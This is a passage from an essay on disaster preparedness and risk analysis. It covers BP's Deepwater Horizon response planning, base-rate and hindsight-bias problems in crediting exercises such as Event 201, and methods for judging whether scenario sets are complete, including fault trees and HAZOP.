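This position has some merit, since a company can't keep ships waiting for every conceivable accident. According to the Coast Guard's review, the national response system had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990. Prevention had also made large spills rarer. But these successes were weak evidence about spills from wells a mile under the sea, and with fewer large spills, fewer Coast Guard staff had ever worked on one.

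Small chances add up across an industry, as they do with floods at nuclear plants. If each deepwater well had a 1-in-10,000 chance of an uncontrolled blowout, the chance of at least one in 5,000 wells would be about 39 per cent. The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling put the spill's economic losses at tens of billions of dollars. If a blowout costs $20 billion, a 1-in-10,000 chance means an expected loss of $2 million per well. Capping equipment would prevent only part of that loss, but many companies can share one set.

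The estimated probability may also have been too low. The commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and thought these mistakes cast doubt on safety throughout the industry. If the estimate assumed competent work, it understated the risk at wells where people cut corners.

More fundamentally, a worst-case plan assumes that the blowout has happened, so the low probability of a blowout has no bearing on whether a claimed recovery rate is true. That low probability can justify spending less on the response, or even accepting that nobody could stop the oil quickly. BP could have written that a deepwater blowout was very unlikely and that it had no tested way to cap one. The regulator would then have had to decide whether to allow the drilling on those terms.

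### Changes since 2010

Under federal guidance in *NTL FAQs for Info Requirements*, operators now calculate the worst case from the 24 hours with the highest flow, usually the first day, and include every productive reservoir that the open well touches. This should give a higher figure than a 30-day average for the same well. But a higher figure alone would repeat BP's mistake of pairing a severe scenario with an unproven response.

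The new attention to duration is more useful. When another company, LLOG, planned a well into reservoirs in the Macondo block, its required estimate was for a blowout that would last 109 days and release 2.23 million barrels. That averages only about 20,000 barrels a day, but the duration means planning for months of work. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, BSEE (2012), which took over regulating offshore safety, also encouraged operators to plan specifically for continuous, high-rate spills.

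Capping equipment has improved most. Oil companies jointly paid for capping stacks, heavy assemblies of valves that a ship can lower onto a leaking well. In 2012 Shell, at the regulator's request, lowered one to a test wellhead under almost 7,000 feet of water, connected it and put it under pressure. Since 2016 federal rules have required operators drilling from floating rigs to have access to such equipment. The 2012 test is much better evidence of the ability to respond than a list of skimmers, because people did the work, and in deeper water than at Macondo. It was easier than capping a real blowout, since no oil was rushing out of the wellhead.

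Government plans were slower to change. In 2019, eight years after the Coast Guard's review, BSEE began a joint project to supply local contingency plans with information on large offshore spills, including the scenarios described in BSEE's *Worst Case Discharge Scenarios* (2022). In 2024 the regulations, in eCFR's *30 CFR Part 254*, still let a company group its facilities when choosing worst cases for a regional plan. Individual projects also get some scrutiny. BP's *Supplemental Development Operations Coordination Document* (2026), for a project in another part of the Gulf, records that the company revised it in February 2026 to add a worst-case table that had been requested, presumably by the regulator.

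In 2018 and 2019, BSEE ran unannounced exercises that included relief-well plans and the procedures for intervening in a well on the seabed, both of which BP's plan had left out. Companies could not choose the date, so they had less chance than the hospital in the invented example to arrange for their best staff to be on duty.

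## The denominator problem: how much credit an exercise deserves

The 2002 spill exercise looks prescient because a drilling rig sank and leaked in the Gulf of Mexico eight years later. Later exercises in the same series featured an earthquake along the Mississippi and a tanker leaking off Maine. Hardly anyone mentions those, because no such spill followed, but they affect how much credit the planners deserve. A match means little without the denominator, which is the number of scenarios or warnings among which somebody found the match, including those that never came true.

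### Matches that happen by chance

Suppose an organisation chooses the subjects of *n* scenarios at random, and each scenario has a chance *p* of resembling some later disaster. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With fifty scenarios and a 2 per cent chance for each, an organisation with no foresight would still have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one match.

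| Number of scenarios | Chance of a match if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of a match if *p* is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |

A detailed scenario has a smaller *p* than a vague one, so a match with it is harder to explain by luck.

Real scenarios are rarely independent, because planners copy one another and prepare for whatever happened last. If all fifty were versions of one influenza pandemic, the chance of a match would be closer to 2 per cent than to 64. But if that pandemic came, dozens of exercises would match it, and people might mistake the copying for expert consensus.

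### What a record of foresight would look like

To tell foresight from luck, compare how probable a planner's whole record would be under each explanation. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = P(record | foresight) ÷ P(record | luck)

The ratio favours foresight if it is above 1 and luck if it is below 1. Someone's new odds on foresight should be their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

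Suppose each scenario written by a guesser has a 2 per cent chance of coming true, and each written by a skilled planner has a 10 per cent chance. If all we know is that one scenario came true, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favour of skill. But suppose we then learn that it was one of fifty, and that the other forty-nine did not come true. A guesser would get exactly one match in fifty about 37 per cent of the time. A skilled planner would do so only about 3 per cent of the time, because they would average five matches. The ratio is now about 0.08, which favours luck.

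Five matches out of fifty would be impressive. The likelihood ratio would be about 68, so a sceptic who had thought only one planner in ten was skilled would now put the chance that this planner was skilled at 88 per cent.

### A hundred thousand warnings

The 1998 report that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center looks less extraordinary when set against the total number of reports on terrorist threats. Richard Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that there had been "tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands" over five or six years (CNN, *Richard Clarke Testifies Before 9/11 Commission*, 2004). If there were 100,000, and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of resembling a later attack, about ten would do so by luck.

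Clarke used the figure to defend intelligence analysts. He added that the information about al-Qaeda using aircraft as weapons was five or six years old and had not, to his knowledge, come up again. His defense was a little generous, because the 9/11 Commission also describes a source who walked into an American consulate in East Asia in 1998 and described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. But officials could not corroborate the story, and they had heard many others.

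The volume of warnings doesn't excuse every failure. By August 2001 the FBI and CIA knew the names of two suspected al-Qaeda members who had entered the United States, including Khalid al-Mihdhar. Very few of the hundred thousand reports can have been that specific. Clarke told the Commission he would like to think that, had he known, he would have put their names and pictures in every newspaper and started a manhunt. But he admitted he couldn't be sure, because he was answering with hindsight.

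### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter had described the analysts' difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, the clues that point to the real danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading clues around them. American intelligence had never had such a complete picture of an enemy, but it also had what she called "a plethora of irrelevant" material, much of it about the war in Europe. Commanders had already gone on alert in June, July and October 1941, and no attack had come.

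In the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, L. B. Kirkpatrick praised Wohlstetter's study but thought its gloomy conclusions applied less to his own time, because the United States had since built up its capacity to analyse intelligence. Clarke's figure suggests that Wohlstetter was right to be gloomy. An agency that collects more information also collects more noise, and it needs more analysts just to perform as well as before.

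A likelihood ratio can also measure how strong a signal is, by comparing how often it appears before an attack with how often it appears at other times. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, uses this approach. Its hypothetical analyst revises the probability of each scenario as signals arrive, and must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for more information.

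Even a strong signal may not justify an alarm if the danger is rare. The world has about 200 epidemics a year, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*, which was named for the idea that the next one would be a severe pandemic. Suppose that one epidemic in 2,000 becomes a pandemic, or about one every ten years, and that some warning sign appears in 90 per cent of pandemics but only 5 per cent of other epidemics. Over ten years, officials who acted on that sign would probably catch the pandemic but would also raise about a hundred false alarms. They might still be right to act each time if acting were cheap enough.

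### Did Event 201 predict COVID-19?

Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* documents stories circulating online by late January 2020 that experts had "predicted" 65 million deaths from the new virus. The number was the death toll in Event 201's scenario. The exercise's organisers replied in their *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that they had made no prediction and that their model's inputs did not resemble the new virus.

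More careful writers made a milder version of the same mistake. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* called the 65 million deaths "an estimate" from a panel of experts, though it added that the number was probably far too high. The organisers chose a severe case to give the players hard decisions, so the death toll was not a forecast of how many people a real coronavirus would kill.

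The choice of a coronavirus is easy to explain without foreknowledge. The organisers modelled their virus largely on SARS, and the SARS and MERS outbreaks had given everyone in the field reason to worry about related viruses. The same centre had held three earlier exercises, Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm and Clade X, none of them about a coronavirus. *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* (Pearce, 2019) describes Dark Winter, in which terrorists released smallpox in American shopping malls. Counting these four exercises, Crimson Contagion and the thirteen British exercises on Hallett's list, at least six of eighteen involved a coronavirus.

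The timing, about two months before the first known cases, is more surprising, but still not very surprising. With six coronavirus exercises from 2003 to 2019, a randomly chosen month had about a 6 per cent chance of falling within two months after one. The true chance must be higher, because eighteen exercises in two countries are only a small part of the world's total.

Some people went further and concluded that the organisers had planned the pandemic. Even if plotters were certain to hold an exercise about their own virus two months before releasing it, the likelihood ratio would be 1 divided by 0.06, or about 17. A theory that had a one-in-a-million chance before would now have a chance of 17 in a million. But plotters would have good reasons not to advertise. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) announced the exercise eight weeks in advance. Three days before it began,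 *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) named the participants and invited anyone to watch online. That behaviour is much more likely from people who want publicity for pandemic preparedness than from plotters, so the real ratio is probably below 1.

Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) cited the exercise for a more respectable claim, that the pandemic was "utterly predictable". That is true in the sense that nearly every expert expected a pandemic at some point, but nobody had predicted this virus in that winter. A prediction that is almost certain to come true one day deserves little credit when it does.

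### Why the past looks predictable

Axios published its article in early March 2020, when readers already knew about the outbreak in Wuhan. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the classic experiments from 1975.

Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes and asked for the probability of each. One group received only the passage. For each of four other groups, he added a sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. The table shows the English-speaking students' results for the war, with about twenty students in each group.

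| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told this outcome was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. The probability rose in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

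Knowing the outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who knew no outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on average, while those told of a British victory rated it at 5.78. Anyone comparing an exercise with a later disaster can similarly come to believe that the features the scenario got right were the ones that mattered all along.

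In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their probability estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed what other students had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. An investigator who asks what an official should have foreseen has much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

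Later studies have mostly supported the general finding. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 of them and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than do about 65 per cent of people who don't know it.

Replications of Fischhoff's own experiments have a more mixed record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), one of the failures, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. It found no significant difference, and only a small effect of 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The two failures may be one study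 counted twice, since both looked at symptoms of depression and reported their result in almost the same words.

Hindsight bias is therefore probably real, but its size varies a lot, so it would be wrong to subtract 10.8 points from whatever an inquiry concludes. Unlike Fischhoff's students, inquiries have emails and minutes from before the event, which can show what people believed at the time. But investigators have also lived with the outcome for years, and it was more upsetting to them than the 1814 war was to the students, which may make their bias larger.

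### Disasters that did not happen

Everything so far suggests giving exercises and warnings less credit, but counting only those that came true can also be unfair to them, because an effective warning may prevent the event it predicted. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) cites Avi Shlaim's argument that if analysts predict a surprise attack and the enemy cancels it because the surprise is lost, the prediction looks false and discredits the analysts. Some of the forty-nine scenarios that "came to nothing" may have done so because somebody prepared.

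In December 1999 the authorities broke up several terrorist plots timed for the millennium, including one against Los Angeles airport. Clarke then wanted money and legal changes to deal with the weaknesses the plots had revealed. He told the Commission it was hard to persuade Congress and the budget office without "body bags" to point to.

False alarms also make later warnings less persuasive. Betts reports that Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and by October he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers who thought war was unlikely.

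The opposite policy, never raising an alarm, can produce an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war and boasted that he was "only wrong twice". His two errors were the world wars, but if he made one forecast a year, he was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

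Katrina, the September 2001 attacks, COVID-19, Fukushima, Dexia and Deepwater Horizon are famous because they ended badly, so nobody can work out from such cases how often exercises succeed. Suppose an investigator studies twenty disasters and finds that planners had written a matching scenario before fifteen of them. Planners then anticipated 75 per cent of the disasters, but if they wrote 3,000 scenarios in those years and only fifteen came true, the success rate per scenario was half a per cent. Neither figure shows whether preparing did any good, because the investigator never looked at places where people prepared and the disaster stayed small.

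Inquiries make the problem worse because investigators search hardest after the worst events. Officials spent years going through the records of the NORAD drills and found scenarios that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. No commission searches the archives of a city that did not flood to see what its planners had imagined.

A single famous failure can still disprove a universal claim, such as President Bush's statement that nobody in government could envision the September attacks. It can also show how systems fail. One flood showed that damage to seaside pumps could disable eleven generators, and engineers elsewhere could then check their own pumps without knowing how common the problem was.

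### Judging exercises by the gaps they reveal

Many people who run exercises would object to scoring their scenarios. Eric Toner, who led the team behind Event 201, called the centre's exercises "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. On this view, a scenario only has to be plausible enough to put people under pressure, and an exercise succeeds if it reveals a gap that someone then closes.

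Most exercises are better judged by what they taught than by whether their scenarios happened. The hospital deserves credit for what it found out about its lifts, even if the mains never fail. Planners need not be embarrassed by the forty-nine scenarios that never happened, as long as each taught them something.

But the gaps an exercise correctly identified also have to be compared with all the gaps it listed. A large exercise can produce dozens of findings, and some, such as poor communication or confusion about who is in charge, turn up after almost any disaster. A planner who lists these every time can almost always claim a match. The share of lessons completed, such as eight of 22 for Cygnus, is more informative because it measures work done.

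An exercise is also weak evidence of unpreparedness if it would have led to the same conclusion for well-prepared players. Pearce reports that each of the centre's fictional pandemics had the same lesson, that the world is nowhere near prepared. That may well have been true every time. But if the organisers would have made the scenario harsher for better-prepared players, the verdict was about as likely whether or not the players were prepared, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The specific gaps an exercise reveals are more informative, since a well-stocked country would not run out of masks in the same scenario.

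Some organisations cannot avoid being judged on their choice of scenario. When TEPCO built for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, or a bank supervisor tested for falling interest rates, the choice determined how much protection people got. Choosing a scenario for this purpose means judging what is likely or severe enough to matter, and it is reasonable to ask how often such judgements turn out well.

### A record that would allow a fair score

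A fair score would need a dated list of scenarios, written before anyone knew which would come true. For each one, the planners would also have to set a deadline and specify which features would count as a match. The invented hospital's entry might define a match for "mains off for a day" as a cut of more than twelve hours to the whole building within five years. The planners could not then count a storm that only flooded the basement.

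The list must include every exercise, even the dull and embarrassing ones. It should also record the gaps each exercise revealed, when they were closed, and any later emergency in which the repair was used. Recording those emergencies would let readers give exercises some credit for disasters that stayed small, though not for an attack that the enemy called off.

The next step would be to estimate how many matches luck alone would produce. One method is to compare each scenario with disasters from the ten years before it was written. Planners tend to copy recent disasters, so this would probably overestimate luck and make the test harsh. The judges should also not know whose exercise they are judging, since people judge their own more generously.

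Parts of such a record already exist. Britain's National Risk Register lists scenarios in advance with broad ranges for their likelihood and impact, but it doesn't define what would count as a match. NHS England's exercise logs record what changed after each exercise, which is the information needed about gaps, but each organisation keeps its own log.

Forecasters have kept more complete scores. In the tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began in 2011, organisers gave each question a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and they scored wrong forecasts as well as right ones. This works best for questions that come up often and resolve within months, such as whether a government will fall by the end of the year. A planner whose scenarios each have a 1-in-1,000 chance would wait a very long time for a score. For rare disasters, a record of the gaps that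 exercises found and closed will therefore usually be more useful than a record of which scenarios matched later events.

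## What it means for a scenario set to be complete

Even a perfect record of exercises would cover only the scenarios that somebody wrote down. Some of the harm in 2020 came from one that British officials had not written down, a pandemic with no vaccine in which contact tracing might work. Anyone who asks whether a scenario set is complete is worried about omissions like this, but "complete" can mean three different things:

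- The set describes every possible future.
- Every possible future falls into some category in the set.
- What the set leaves out is too small to change the decision.

Planners usually need a scenario set that is good enough for the decision they face. In that sense, a set is complete when its residual risk, the risk carried by all the scenarios outside it, is too small to change what they would do. No set can describe every possible future, even if it gives each one a category by including "everything else".

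### Why nobody can list every future

A list of every possible power outage at the invented hospital would never end, because the outage could last thirty hours, or thirty hours and one minute, with any number of patients on ventilators.

Engineers who plan to bury nuclear waste have the same problem on a much longer timescale. Spent fuel loses 99.9 per cent of its initial radioactivity in 10,000 years, but analysts may have to look a million years ahead. Over that time the climate, the groundwater and the waste canisters can change in infinitely many ways. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) therefore puts the chance that any one scenario will exactly match what happens at zero.

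Analysts group similar futures, but two teams can group them differently. In the 1990s the British waste company Nirex and the government inspectorate that would judge its application chose different methods. After a trial of its own method, the inspectorate concluded that scenarios underestimate the risk. Reviewers objected that the trial had not used the scenario method's full capabilities. *Review of Scenario Selection Approaches for Performance Assessment of High-Level Waste Repositories* (Bonano and Baca, 1995) recounts this dispute and adds that nearly everyone who wrote about uncertainty in such assessments mentioned completeness, but nobody had a single method for dealing with it.

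### A category for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick proposed the "everything else" category in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American analysis of nuclear accidents. The critics argued that any list of accidents is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so nobody should trust the results, however careful the work. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that risk analysis has this limitation but did not see it as a reason to stop building reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have it too.

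That reply has limited force because, although every option has unlisted scenarios, they may be more dangerous for some options than for others. Engineers have run coal-fired power stations for more than a century, so an accident of an unlisted kind is probably rarer and less harmful there than at a new type of reactor. Someone choosing between the two can reasonably count that against the reactor.

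The new category, *s*ₙ₊₁, holds every scenario that is not among the *N* already listed, which makes the list "logically complete". Kaplan and Garrick admitted that this looks like a trick, but defended it because it turns a vague worry into the question of how probable the category is. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to work out how much the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet should change their estimate.

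Suppose the hospital has gone fifty years without an unlisted kind of emergency. If such emergencies came once in ten years on average, the chance of a fifty-year gap would be only about 0.5 per cent. If they were as rare as the 1,000-year flood, the chance would again be 95 per cent, and if they came once in 10,000 years, it would be 99.5 per cent. Fifty years without one seems to rule out frequent surprises, but it hardly helps to distinguish rare ones from very rare ones.

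The category of unlisted scenarios has no past events, but that may not rule out even frequent surprises. As Kaplan and Garrick explain, analysts would have moved any such event to the main list, so the record would be blank however often surprises came. If 1,000 kinds of emergency are unlisted and each happens once in 1,000 years on average, about 49 kinds will happen and join the list in fifty years. The other 951 will still have no past events, but together they will cause almost one surprise a year. To learn how common surprises are, analysts would have to count the events that were not on the list when they happened.

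The original definition of risk as a set of scenarios with their probabilities and harms also implied, awkwardly, that two teams that list different scenarios for the same plant have found two different risks. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, removed the particular list from the definition and treated it as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios determined by the problem rather than by anyone's method. They considered the difficulty conceptual rather than practical. Their change at least makes it meaningful to call a list incomplete, although nobody can look up the true set to see what is missing.

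### Complete enough to decide

Tosoni and colleagues called a scenario set "comprehensive" if it covers enough to judge whether a repository is safe. In their 2018 review, they suggested that it should cover every scenario in which some part of the repository misses its performance target. This can save a lot of work. In their simplified example, analysts calculate the damage to a copper canister from the heaviest load first, then try lighter ones. Some of the copper survives at 40 megapascals, and a lighter load can't do more damage, so they can skip the loads from 5 to 30 megapascals. The shortcut fails for any hazard that does more harm at a moderate level than at an extreme one.

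A year later they offered a more general definition. Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, tied comprehensiveness to "residual uncertainty", meaning the uncertainty that remains about the estimate of risk. A set is comprehensive when this uncertainty is small enough to conclude that the system is safe, or that it is not. If the risk lies between *r*₁ and *r*₂ and the limit is *L*, the analysts can stop when

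*r*₂ < *L* (safe) or *r*₁ > *L* (unsafe).

For example, the hospital's planner estimates that the yearly chance of losing all power from the listed scenarios is between 0.002 and 0.004. She thinks everything else adds at most 0.003, so the total is between 0.002 and 0.007. The board will move the generators out of the basement if the total exceeds some limit.

| Board's limit, per year | Position of the range 0.002–0.007 | Can the board decide? |
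|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Entirely below the limit | Yes, leave the generators |
| 0.005 | On both sides of the limit | No |
| 0.001 | Entirely above the limit | Yes, move the generators |

The same scenarios are enough for one decision but not for another, so calling a set complete makes little sense without naming the decision. A complete set can also show that the current arrangement is unacceptable. If the limit is 0.001, the planner doesn't need to look for more scenarios, because the ones she has already show that the generators must move.

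The planner's figure of 0.003 is hard to establish. In an illustrative case, *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2019) estimated the chance that the radiation dose from a repository near the surface would exceed a safety threshold. The range based on experts' beliefs was 0.03 to 99 per cent. Computer simulations narrowed it to between 3.3 and 86 per cent, which is still too wide to settle much. The range also reflects only what the model includes. If the experts forgot a process that could release radiation, the range would be no wider, and with enough simulations it could become narrow but still be wrong.

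### Left out on purpose

Analysts leave out many scenarios they know about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses "completeness uncertainty" to cover both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed way to handle, such as ageing equipment and the way a company is organised.

Bjerga, Aven and Flage (2018), in *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management*, collected nine reasons why an analysis might omit something, mostly from the NRC's guidance. In eight of them, the analysts knowingly leave it out, for example because it is outside the scope of the study, seems negligible, or would cost too much to examine. The ninth reason is that nobody has thought of it.

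Analysts can investigate a known omission and decide whether it matters. The NRC's measures for unknown omissions don't require anyone to identify the missing scenario. It recommends safety margins and several layers of defence, and it wants operators to watch how a plant performs. In 2009 it described a programme of "monitoring, feedback, and corrective action".

The NRC typically judges a known omission by its probability, but Bjerga and his co-authors think this is too narrow. They imagine a Norwegian fjord where a rockslide could send a wave over a hamlet of fifty people. Fishing boats may enter the fjord on only one day a year, so a wave is very unlikely to catch them, but if it did, up to thirty fishermen might die. Rain and snow are common there but would probably add no more than one death. They therefore include the fishermen in the model and leave the weather in a category called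 "Other". They also consider how much is known about each omission, because a low probability based on poor knowledge is a weak reason to leave something out.

Bjerga and colleagues also call "completeness uncertainty" obsolete, because "Other" completes any list and analysts can treat the remaining doubt as error in the model. But a list with that category is complete only in the sense that everything has a place on it. The people in the hamlet still need to know how many deaths the events under "Other" might cause. Bjerga and colleagues accept that the category may hold many surprises where knowledge is poor.

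Planners who say a catastrophe was unforeseeable may be excusing an omission they could have fixed. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He wrote that analysts know how to do more complete work but often don't because the regulations don't demand it. Garrick was criticising his own profession after more than sixty years in it, so this is fairly strong evidence that many gaps are deliberate. Britain's pandemic planning had a gap of this kind, because seven years before COVID-19 government advisers had said that an outbreak of a new disease was likely.

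### The argument that nobody can show completeness

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that nobody will ever be able to show that a set is complete:

1. A set is complete only if its residual risk is too small to change the decision.
2. The residual risk includes scenarios that nobody has thought of.
3. Nobody can estimate the probability or harm of a scenario without having thought of it.
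4. So nobody can estimate the residual risk.
5. So nobody can show that a set is complete.

The weak step is from 3 to 4. People often know a total without knowing its parts, even though nobody can estimate the risk of a particular scenario without thinking of it. An electricity company can record how many hours its customers spend without power, including hours lost to causes that surprised its engineers. The harm may also have an upper limit. A hospital with 400 beds can't have more than 400 inpatients in danger when the power fails, unless it has overfilled its wards.

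These estimates need a long record or a low ceiling. Disasters that happen once in thousands of years leave too short a record, and the ceiling for a pandemic is too high to reassure anyone. In such cases the sceptic is right that nobody can prove a set complete, although evidence can still make its completeness more or less believable. Proving a set incomplete is far easier, because one important omission is enough.

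### Complete in consequences but not in causes

Planners can also avoid the problem of unknown causes by listing what might be lost. Suppose the hospital depends on six things: power, water, oxygen, staff, computers and open roads. Almost anything that harms its patients on a large scale will do so by removing at least one of them. The six can fail in 63 combinations, which is a lot to consider but finite, unlike the number of possible causes. Some repository analysts work similarly, starting from a failed barrier and asking what could have led to it. Nuclear operators apply the same idea when they keep portable pumps for a loss of cooling from any cause.

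The fjord is a good test of this approach. Bjerga and colleagues replaced "rockslide" in their model with "wave", so that the model would also cover waves with other causes, such as an underwater landslide. They assumed two deaths if the warning system works and forty if it doesn't. Suppose the system normally fails one time in ten. A wave then kills an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 people. But an earthquake that shakes the rock loose may also cut the power to the alarm. If the system fails in half of such cases, the average for those cases is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 21.

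The cause therefore still matters after the wave has started, because it changes the chance that the response will work. Grouping all waves together is safe only if the alarm is about equally reliable whatever the cause. The cause of a staff shortage matters for the same reason. If a third of the hospital's nurses are on strike, it can hire others from an agency, but in a pandemic some of the agency's nurses are ill too, and every other hospital wants the healthy ones.

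The approach can pass this test if planners count the response among the things they might lose. Garrick wanted nuclear risk assessments to include failed communications, blocked access to the site and the loss of first responders. The hospital would similarly add replacement staff, fuel deliveries and help from its neighbours to the original six items. Nine items make 511 combinations, so planners must again choose which to examine, and they will need some idea of the causes to know which losses tend to happen together.

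A list of losses can itself be incomplete, because an attack can do harm without taking anything away. If an intruder altered the doses in the hospital's drug records, nobody would notice, because the computers would still be running and the staff would still be at work.

### Attackers who choose something else

A method of attack, unlike a flood, can become more likely when a plan leaves it out, because an attacker may learn what the defenders have prepared for and do something else.

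Suppose a building has ten equally good entrances and the owner blocks nine. This stops 90 per cent of attempts by burglars who choose an entrance at random, but none by a burglar who knows about the open one. The owner's estimate that this entrance carried only a tenth of the risk was correct when all ten were open, but blocking the other nine made it wrong.

Real attackers have less freedom than this burglar. The remaining method may be harder or do less damage, and they may not find it. But they adapt, as al-Qaeda did when some of its recruits failed to enter the United States. People who mean no harm can have a similar effect, as bankers do when they buy assets whose risk a published stress test underestimates.

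Planners of nuclear waste repositories must consider that people may dig into the waste, and they have long struggled with the difference between accidental and deliberate digging. Bonano and Baca reported that participants at a 1989 workshop thought they could cautiously project present drilling rates into the future. This is reasonable for a company that drills for minerals without knowing the waste is there, but it is little use for someone who wants the waste, because that person will look for the repository. They also reported that specialists were still debating whether to include deliberate intrusion at all.

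Keeping the scenario set secret helps somewhat, but it also hides the set from outsiders who might notice a gap. Against an attacker, a set is complete only if someone who had read it could find no other method dangerous enough to change the defenders' decision. Defenders have to recheck the set whenever they block a method, because the attacker's best remaining option may be one they had left out as too unattractive.

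Preparing for consequences helps here too, because surgeons can treat blast injuries even if no one foresaw how the bomb would get in. But an attacker can also study the response and place a second bomb where the ambulances will park.

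## Methods for testing whether a scenario set is complete enough

Planners who have finished a scenario set face two questions from Ladkin's *Ontological Analysis* (2005): "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" No method lets them answer yes to the first with certainty. But some methods make it harder to overlook things, and others give a rough idea of how much is missing, which may be enough to decide whether to keep looking.

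### The same questions for every pipe

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a way of searching a plant's drawings for possible problems. Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed it in 1963. A small team goes through the drawings one pipe or tank at a time, combining a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", with the relevant quantities, such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each combination, the team writes down possible causes and consequences, and either agrees on a remedy or assigns someone to find one.

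The invented hospital could do this for the pipe that carries diesel to its generators. "No flow" suggests a closed valve or an empty tank, and "less flow" suggests a clogged filter. "Other than diesel" suggests water in the fuel, and somebody may then ask how water could get into the basement. The planner didn't ask that question when she took her hazards from the risk register, because the register treated floods and power cuts separately.

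At the end, the team can show that it asked every question about every pipe, but it can't show that it thought of every answer. If someone writes "valve closed" beside "no flow", the box is filled in even if there are five other causes. For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts study the same workplaces independently and compared their results. He attributed omissions partly to the analysts' use of rules of thumb rather than a search procedure certain to reach every cause.

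A list of common causes helps a team find scenarios it might otherwise miss. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, tried several methods while designing a small methanol plant in Denmark. They used blank forms for an early version of the plant, and forms with printed causes for the version the company built. For the equipment common to both versions, they recorded 9 possible disturbances with the blank forms and 19 with the printed causes. The team had also gained practice by then, so the forms may not explain the whole increase. The printed causes seemed to help most towards the end of a long session, when the team was running out of imagination and patience.

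### Fault trees, catalogues and control structures

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the disaster at the top, asks what could cause it and what could cause each of those causes, and stops at failures whose probabilities she can estimate. An event in the tree may need several causes at once or only one of several.

The hospital loses all power only if the mains and the generators fail together. If the mains fail for a day once in 50 years and the generators fail one time in 20, this happens once in 1,000 years. But if a flood also stops the generators in one out of five of these power cuts, it happens about once in 200 years. An analyst who leaves out the flood will underestimate how often the hospital loses all power by a factor of about five.

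Analysts of nuclear waste repositories begin with a catalogue of features, events and processes that could affect how the site develops, such as the climate or the flow of groundwater. Experts compile the catalogue in workshops, remove what doesn't matter, sort the rest and check it. They then ask which items affect which others. A simplified example in a review by Tosoni and colleagues has twelve items and therefore 132 possible influences. Going through them helps analysts notice combinations that a plain list would hide, such as groundwater washing away the material around a waste canister and then flowing faster through the gaps. But the items are still limited to what the experts know. Tosoni and colleagues also warn that workshops tend to favour consensus over diversity, so a second workshop may add little.

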